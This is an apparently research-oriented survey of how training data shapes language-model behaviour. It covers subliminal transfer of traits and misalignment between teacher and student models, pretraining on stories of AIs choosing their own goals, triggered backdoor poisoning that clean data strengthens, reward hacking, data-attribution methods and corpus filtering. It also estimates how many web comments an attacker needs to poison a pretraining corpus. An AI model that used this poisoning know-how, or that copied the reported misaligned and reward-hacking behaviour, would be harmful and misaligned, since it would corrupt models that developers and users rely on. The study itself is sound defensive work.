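Companies often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually after filtering those outputs. This is called distillation. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait can get through such a filter. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every reply that was not a plain list, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on lists from a teacher without the owl instruction caused no such shift. The researchers call this transfer of a trait subliminal learning.

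Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions that a second model rated as harmless, which removed 56% of the teacher's output. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

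Two tests make it unlikely that the lists contain hints too subtle for the filter to catch. First, the preference did not reliably pass from teacher to student when the two came from different starting models, although a real hint about owls should work on any capable model. (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, but they reportedly share a starting point.) Second, when the researchers placed the lists in GPT-4.1 nano's context instead of training it on them, its preferences did not change. The second result suggests that the same lists could shift a model's preferences as training data but have no effect as retrieved passages.

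Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. For a simple squared-error measure of imitation, the core of the argument is short. Let teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number task respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

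*s* = η *J*ᵀ*J* *d*,

where η is the learning rate, and therefore

*d* · *s* = η ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

Whatever the task is, the student's change never points away from the teacher's. Unless the product is exactly zero, which is rare, the student moves at least slightly towards everything the teacher learned, including the trait. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same *d* no longer means the same thing for both. The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so it shows that transmission is possible but not how strong it will be.

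Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter. A number called the rank sets the adapter's size. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when training and test used the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% when the test had none. The untrained model named it in 8.9%.

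Clarke and colleagues report evidence against the strong form of this claim. They trained all the weights of the small open model Gemma-3-4b-it on number lists, and it picked up the teacher's trait in all nine runs. It later lost the trait in six of them, so transmission without an adapter may be possible but unstable. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, help explain the irregular results. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that produces a trait when added while the model runs. Students always learned the teacher's vector, but how much their answers changed depended on how well that vector steers the model. The teacher and student may not always need to start from the same model either, since *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes a variant that crosses model families.

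### Stories about how AIs behave

Pretraining corpora contain a great deal of text about AI systems, including fiction about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive models. A model continuing a conversation as "an AI assistant" might draw on such text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

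Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, generated 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. Each question put the tested model in a situation with two possible actions, such as building a successor that serves its developers or one that serves the model's own goals. For each of 2,671 questions, other models generated thousands of documents, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI in a similar situation made the good or the bad choice. They generated none for the remaining questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

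| Training corpus | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the added text did not cover. The bad examples added six points on the matching questions and none elsewhere. Each corpus had only one training run, so chance could explain the six-point rise, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%.

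Post-training weakened the differences without removing them. When told in the system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had seen good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. However, the model that had seen extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which simple imitation does not explain. Tice and colleagues also report that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment.

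OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same documents, either all good or all bad, and then gave it reasoning training without any safety training. On the original questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In tests of ordinary chat, good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both versions did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. In agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both good and bad documents may make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

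Later fine-tuning examples can also override what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion weights on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher. In one version the dispatcher follows a charter of rules, and in another it maximises profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to choosing the same ship. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model trained on the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit lowered this to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for it.

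Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical fine-tuning can produce different values depending on which documents the model was trained on beforehand, which agrees with the 90% result. Descriptions of good behaviour seem to matter most when the later examples don't make the motive clear, and a few examples that clearly show a different motive can override them.

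### Clean data that strengthens a poison

The poisoned examples in *Homeopathic Learning* had little or no effect until Clarke and colleagues diluted them. The title refers to homeopathy, whose followers believe that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It continued lists of numbers for prompts in which the user was called Michael, and a filter removed everything except integers. The same model, without the German instruction, produced the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

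After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the student never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German in 72.0% of cases when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never without it. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture still produced no German answers, so the longer training was not the reason. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers in at most 4.0% of cases.

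The researchers also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with only clean lists, 58.7% with 30% poisoned and 0% with only poisoned lists. The exact peak is uncertain, since a second series of runs averaged 36.7% at the same share and peaked at a share of 35%. The German answers required both clean and poisoned lists, just as the refund required both halves of the rule, so someone who tested either set separately would measure no effect.

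Three further experiments did not involve subliminal learning:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | What the researchers counted | Poison only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 outdated bird names, asked for by Michael | 20,000 bird names still in use, asked for by others | Answers in the manner of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking under an inoculation prompt | Ordinary answers under a normal prompt | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
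| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | 9,000 images of the same digits without it, labelled correctly | Patched images of other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

All the bird names came from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. The model that scored the answers was lenient. In tests on Gemma-3-4b-it, the main human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of 220 answers that the scoring model had marked as 19th-century. The true rates are probably well below the reported ones, although the model scored answers the same way with and without clean data.

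In the reward-hacking experiment, every training set had 970 examples. The mixture that reached 15.7% contained only about 194 poisoned examples, yet it produced a higher rate than the fully poisoned set. Under a normal assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as for the untrained model. Leaving the prompt off the good examples during inoculation prompting therefore carries a risk. It keeps the behaviour out of ordinary use, but it also teaches the model more clearly to associate the behaviour with the prompt.

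The digit experiment used a small image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to language models. When the 9,000 added images, all correctly labelled, showed the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of 0 to 4, the error rate fell to 6.2%, so the extra data had to show the same digits as the poison.

Similar controls for text gave less consistent results. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate back to 0%. In the reward-hacking experiment, a general instruction dataset called Alpaca still raised misalignment to 9.7%. The German result also required the trigger names. When the researchers removed them from all examples, the rate was 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

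### Why contrast helps: a small regression

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Suppose a student can attribute German to two features of an example, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let *b*₁ be the amount it attributes to the task and *b*₂ the amount it attributes to the trigger. Poisoned lists contain both features and have a German score of 1, which stands for the teacher's hidden tendency. Clean lists contain only the task and have a score of 0. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean lists, the student minimises

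*n*ₚ(1 − *b*₁ − *b*₂)² + *n*꜀*b*₁² + *a b*₁² + *c b*₂².

The first two terms measure how badly the student fits the poisoned and the clean lists. The last two penalize it for moving away from the original model. The task takes up most of each example and the name only a word, so a small adjustment to the task coefficient has a large effect. Attributing German to the task therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and *a* is much smaller than *c*.

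With 100 poisoned lists, no clean lists, *a* = 1 and *c* = 30, attributing everything to the task (*b*₁ = 1, *b*₂ = 0) fits perfectly with a penalty of 1. Attributing everything to the trigger fits equally well but has a penalty of 30, so training favours the task. The student then does not show the trait in ordinary conversation, because a chat question may contain the name Michael but no list to continue.

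Now add 2,000 clean lists. Attributing German to the task predicts it for all of them, wrongly, and adds 2,000 to the total. Attributing it to the trigger still costs only 30. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best compromise:

*b*₂ = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *n*꜀)).

| Clean lists added to 100 poisoned ones | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
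| 100 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Multiplying all these quantities by 50 gives the main experiment's 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, and the constants in Clarke and colleagues' own illustration (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500). Because they chose these constants by hand, only the shape of the curve is meaningful, not how close 0.76 is to the measured 72.0%.

Under the formula, *b*₂ cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), however many clean lists there are. This limit is 0.77 for 100 poisoned lists and 0.25 for 10, which fits the finding that Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones before it answered in German at all. The full version of the formula replaces *n*꜀ with *q n*꜀ to allow for clean data that only partly resembles the poison, where *q* runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). For a fixed total, the best poisoned share is then roughly √*q*/(1 +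 √*q*), which is 50% for a perfect match. The observed peak at 30% would correspond to a *q* of about 0.18.

Measurements of the model's internal state also support the explanation. The German instruction shifts the original model's state by 736 units. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the state moved 100 units in the German direction for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for prompts without it. Both shifts were too small to show in the answers. After training on the mixture, the state moved 600 units for prompts with the name and hardly at all for the others.

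Some results contradict the formula. It predicts that poisoned lists alone will have almost no effect, however many there are, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 of them. Taken literally, it also rules out ordinary subliminal learning, in which a student names owls in conversation after training only on the teacher's lists. The formula leaves out how training divides data into batches. With 500 poisoned lists, raising the number of clean lists from 50,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest rate from 16% to between 0% and 2%, because most batches no longer contained any poisoned lists.

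Clean data made little difference in the pretraining experiments on backdoors. In subliminal learning experiments by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), cited by Clarke and colleagues, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the trait. Homeopathic learning seems to require poisoned data that is too weak to work alone and a trigger that the clean data lacks. It did not occur with the risky financial advice, where as few as 200 poisoned examples made the student misaligned.

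The language models had only about 4 and 8 billion weights, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets for the experiments. Nearly all the language-model runs used LoRA adapters, and none tested pretraining. Clarke and colleagues had Claude reproduce all the results from the written descriptions, which checks the descriptions but is not an independent replication. In a web-scale corpus, clean text on the same subject usually surrounds poisoned text. The danger is therefore greatest when someone checks a small dataset by itself and then mixes it with others.

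## How can the training documents behind a behaviour be found?

When a finished model misbehaves, its developer may want to know which training documents caused the behaviour. The exact test is to retrain the model without a suspected document, but developers can rarely afford to do this even once, and the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3 7B contains about six billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Researchers therefore rely on data attribution to estimate what retraining would show.

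### Influence functions

The best-known estimate of a training example's effect is the influence function. The method gives one training example slightly more weight, instead of removing it, and calculates how fast the output changes. It comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang first used it in machine learning in 2017, according to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022).

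Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss *J*(θ) over *n* examples, where the loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example *z*. Now let *z* count extra by a small amount ε, so that training minimises *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). At the new minimum θ(ε) the gradient is zero:

∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives

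*H* · dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*).

Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. For an output *f* that depends on the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence of *z*:

d*f*/dε = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*).

The rightmost factor, the gradient of the example's loss, shows how that loss changes with a small rise in each weight. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way, to lower the loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves as the weights change. Its inverse makes the movement small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights there would worsen the predictions for other examples, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the output then converts the movement of the weights into a change in the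 answer. An ordinary example has a share of 1/*n* in the average loss, so its estimated counterfactual effect is the influence divided by *n*.

### A regression with four parcels

Suppose the shop predicts shipping costs as a price per kilogram, fitted to four past parcels. Two parcels of 1 kg cost €2 each, one of 2 kg cost €4, and another of 2 kg was wrongly recorded as costing €9. With half the squared error as the loss, the best price is the sum of weight times cost, divided by the sum of squared weights, which is 30/10, or €3 per kilogram. Without the wrong record it would be €2, so the exact effect of that record is to raise the price by €1 per kilogram.

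For the estimate, the output is the price, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is the average squared weight, 2.5. The wrong record is €3 above the predicted €6, so the gradient of its loss is −2 × 3 = −6. The influence is −1 × (1/2.5) × (−6) = 2.4, and dividing by four gives an estimated effect of €0.60.

| Parcel | Exact effect on the price | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, €2 (each of the two) | −0.11 | −0.10 |
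| 2 kg, €4 | −0.67 | −0.40 |
| 2 kg, €9 (wrong) | +1.00 | +0.60 |

The estimate gets the signs and the order right but understates the effects, because it uses a Hessian that still includes the parcel being removed. This error almost disappears in a larger dataset. With 100 copies of each parcel, removing one wrong record lowers the price by €0.00602, and the estimate is €0.00600. But removing all 100 wrong records lowers the price by €1, while their estimated effects add up to only €0.60. Sums of single scores can be further off when examples duplicate or complete one another, as the two kinds of refund passage did. This makes homeopathic learning a hard case, since the clean lists matter only in combination with the poisoned ones.

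### Fitting the method to large models

The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. It may also have no inverse, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Practical methods use a smaller approximation of the Hessian and add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping.

K-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer of the network separately and writes its part of the Hessian as a product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices of about 17 million numbers each replace one of about 280 trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC. The crudest option ignores curvature and scores an example by how closely its gradient resembles that of the output.

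Gradients are also large, since each has one entry per weight. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shortens each gradient to *k* numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. The curvature table then has only *k* × *k* entries. Shortening the gradients too much loses information. In one test, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found that TRAK picked the correct top example 68% of the time with *k* = 1,350 but 26% with *k* = 450. Park and colleagues found that accuracy also falls if *k* grows too large.

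Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, start from real retraining. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Influence*, the researcher trains many models on different subsets of the data and fits a simple surrogate that predicts the output from the choice of subset. In its linear form, the surrogate is

*f̂*(*w*) = *b* + τ₁*w*₁ + … + τₙ*w*ₙ,

where *w*ᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example *i* and 0 if not, and τᵢ is the example's score. Because some subsets leave out one of two duplicates, the other can receive a score above zero, which it would not get if it were removed from the full dataset. The cost is a large number of training runs. *DsDm* (2024) avoids most of them by estimating the scores from projected gradients, averaged over several models.

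Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do not use the Hessian in *MAGIC*. Training is a long chain of small updates, and their method works backwards through them from the output. At each update it calculates how the emphasis on each example in that batch affected the output, then adds up these contributions over the whole run. This gives the exact derivative for that run, even if training stopped early, but it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for every output studied. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many outputs, so they can estimate the scores for each output from a few well-chosen mixtures. The largest language model they used had 92 million weights.

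### Checking estimates against retraining

The linear datamodelling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the effect of retraining a model without some of its training examples. Researchers choose a random set of examples to remove and add up the method's scores for that set to predict how the model's output will change. They then retrain the model without those examples and measure the actual change. After repeating this for many random sets, they calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which compares only their order. The score is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

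Removing each of the six possible pairs of the four parcels gives a score of about 0.95, although five of the six predicted changes are at most half the true size. A high score therefore supports using the estimates to rank the examples, but doesn't mean the estimated sizes are right.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four data attribution methods in their paper on the software library *Bergson*. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They studied 50 outputs and retrained the model 400 times.

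| Method | What it uses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with shortened gradients | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom report a similar gap for Gemma-2B, a model with two billion weights. When they removed a random 1% of its fine-tuning data, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

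MAGIC's near-perfect scores come from retrained models that keep the original starting weights and data order, so they apply to one particular model and not to what a new run with a different random seed would produce. The scores also fall as the share of training data removed grows towards 20%. Random removals rarely test the effect of removing the highest-scoring examples together, which is what an investigator usually wants to do.

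### Matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) solves the simpler problem of finding where an output's wording occurs in the training corpus. The tool relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a program can halve the part left to search at each step, so it can find a phrase among six trillion positions in about 43 steps. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the corpus, then ranks the documents containing them with BM25, a standard formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones.

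A match proves that the text was in the corpus, which is useful if someone suspects the model of copying, but it doesn't show that the document caused the output. If the shop's assistant writes "within 90 days of delivery", the tool might find hundreds of pages with this phrase, including pages about warranties. The model might have given the same answer without any of them. The tool would also miss a page that allows refunds for "three months", although that page might have contributed to the answer.

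Changed wording also makes sources harder to find in practice. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables broke longer pieces of code into short fragments that many documents share, and the text-matching tool OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. Text matching would also fail for subliminal learning, where a model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by another model with that preference.

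### Tests on pretraining data

Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models at large scale, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. They checked their estimates against a related quantity that takes less computation, rather than by retraining. Their models had only been pretrained, so the results concern which texts made a response possible, not why the finished assistant gave it.

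Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the method on pretraining data with known content. They trained one model on the full data and another after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They then selected test questions that only the full model got right and checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. The models were small and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The whole project took 1,730 GPU-hours.

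Success varied with the property. Sentences of the removed kind made up as much as 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives. BM25 found reflexives every time. For facts that link two names, such as a city and its country, the removed kind made up at most 35% of the top ten. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences for a fact contained only one of the two names.

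Some of these apparent misses may be real causes. Removing the sentences that support the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model could often answer correctly without them. The evidence for grammar is more direct. Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) removed high-scoring sentences that did not contain the construction being tested, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences. An investigator tracing the false refund rule should therefore expect high scores for pages that never state it.

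### Removing data to make models safer

Several groups have tested whether attribution can find the fine-tuning data that makes a model unsafe. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They scored each example's influence with EK-FAC, then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, using 12 random seeds for each way of choosing what to remove. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, was less useful, because removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate.

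The scores thus contain information that reading the examples doesn't reveal, but the improvement is small for the amount of data removed. The remaining examples are still bad advice, and training on only the lowest-scoring 5% still produced about 20% misaligned answers.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) filtered Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of realistic size. Most of its 939,343 examples look harmless. The researchers computed gradients for only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model, left out the Hessian and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of known unsafe responses. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They then fine-tuned three other models and attacked them with strings of text optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests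 for which the attack succeeded.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also worked better than random removal, and the models mostly kept their abilities. The removed examples included many failed program runs and arithmetic told as a story, which a person looking for dangerous content would probably not have removed. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these features are the cause. The models also remained easy to attack, with attacks succeeding at least 30% of the time.

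In this case, scores from one small model helped models of other families. Paulo and colleagues found that scores transferred less well, and for some datasets the scores of two models were negatively correlated. One explanation is that scores from different models match on which broad kinds of data weaken safety, but differ on which of several thousand harmful examples matters most. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also reports that data has similar effects on small and large models, which would let a developer score data on a smaller, cheaper model.

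Quirke and colleagues used the more exact MAGIC to trace biosecurity knowledge to individual tokens. They fine-tuned a 7B model, whose developers had filtered its pretraining data, on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity text. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest MAGIC scores and retraining raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal. They don't report how many more questions the model got wrong, so the practical effect is unclear.

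Faster methods can be enough when the unwanted trait is easy to recognise. Kowal and colleagues took a direction in a model's internal activity that represents "evil" and measured how strongly each training example activated it. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. They applied the method to a public set of assistant conversations and trained Qwen2-7B on only the 5% with the safest scores. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its average score for harmful behaviour was lower, at 0.8 out of 100 compared with 2.3. The method sometimes failed when the link between data and trait was less obvious, as with wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

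### Do influence estimates fail on large networks?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found influence estimates fairly accurate for shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, which undid its safety training. When used to find the example that had most influenced a harmful answer, three gradient-based methods picked a harmful example in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts did so in 97.7%. The researchers attribute the poor results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and to uncertain convergence. Their most basic objection is that a change in the weights need not change what the model does.

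Bae and colleagues had already defended the use of influence functions for neural networks in general. Retraining from scratch starts from new random weights and may end at a different solution, whereas an influence function describes small movements around the existing one. Damping keeps those movements smaller still, and retraining a half-finished model also changes it by training it for longer. These differences accounted for most of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. The estimates agreed much better with the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. They are good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but they do not show whether a model trained without a document would have behaved differently.

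The MAGIC results weaken the objection about weights and behaviour. The exact derivative predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly when a small amount of training data was removed. If influence were the wrong concept for language models, the exact derivative should have predicted badly, as the approximations did. The approximations therefore seem to be the main problem. However, these results only cover loss on test texts, and a derivative may be worse at predicting whether an agent issues a particular command.

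Counting the harmful examples a method finds is also a limited test, because it shows how well the method recognises harmful text, not how well it measures that text's effect on the model. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC less well, but filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did. The same caution applies to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), whose method found 250 harmful examples among 5,000 with nearly 100% precision.

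*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines were sometimes competitive. The safest use of attribution scores is to shortlist documents for testing. The developer can then retrain the model without the shortlisted documents and compare it with a model retrained without a random set of the same size.

### Who can run these analyses

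Each method requires a different kind of access. Text matching needs only the corpus, while influence functions also need the final weights. MAGIC and SOURCE need both, plus states saved during training, which the developers of Llama and Qwen have not published. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can therefore apply MAGIC and SOURCE to these models only for fine-tuning they carry out themselves.

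Outsiders can study pretraining for only a few open projects, such as the Olmo models and *Dolma* (2024), a public corpus of three trillion tokens. Developers of closed models usually describe their training data in general terms, as Anthropic does for Claude. Someone who can only use the finished model cannot compute gradients or search the training data for matching text, so only the developer can trace a behaviour to documents.

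This also leaves the choice of method to the developer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. For example, a developer in a dispute over a copyrighted book could report the method that gives the book the lowest score, and the book's author could not run the others.

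## What can be checked in a corpus before a model is trained on it?

Removing a document before training takes almost no effort if someone can tell that it should be removed, whereas tracing a trained model's behaviour back to its documents takes gradients, saved weights and often retraining. Developers therefore pass a corpus through a series of checks, usually starting with those that need the least computation, so that the more demanding ones have less text to process. Most of these checks are meant to remove junk, and they catch poisoned documents only by accident.

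### Files, duplicates and web comments

Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages later. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can buy an address on such a list and put different content there. To catch this, the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each downloaded page and compares it with the hash from the original collection. This doesn't help if the page already contained the false refund rule when the dataset was first collected.

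Next, a program removes documents that are identical or nearly so. If hundreds of websites have copied the refund rule word for word, the model trains on only one copy. Reworded copies usually get through. Hu and colleagues had a model write their poisoned documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, which means few of them would match.

Filters for language and quality come next. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets past them. They replaced existing reader comments with their own text in stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the pages through the filters of an open pretraining corpus. Each percentage below is a share of what passed the previous stage.

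| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the extraction of plain text | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus has to comment on roughly 190,000, which is feasible with automated commenting. The filters remove most of the pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed the last three stages at a rate of 7.2%, similar to the 5.5% for poisoned pages. The filters score whole pages, and a planted comment averaged only about 38 words.

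Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A fluent comment that gives the refund period as 90 days would probably survive rewriting.

### Removing a whole subject

Filters work better when the developer knows which subject to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a corpus of about 410 million documents and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens and mid-training used 50 billion.

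The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The strong version of the filter removes the rest, which make up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version passes them to a small classifier and keeps those it labels harmless. Filtering added only 0.83% to the compute used for training, even when the classifier was used for both training stages.

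On a test set rich in biology papers, the word list found 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. With the classifier at a less cautious setting, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, so most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless.

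The researchers measured hazardous knowledge in two ways, using questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of facts related to biological weapons. In one, the model chose among four visible answers. In the other, it never saw the options together, and the researchers counted the answer it gave the highest probability as its choice. Guessing scores 25% in both.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options visible | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
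|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their remaining score with the options visible may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

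O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 documents of such questions. Both gained around two points on the hazardous questions, so the gap between them remained.

### Retraining the model and supplying the facts

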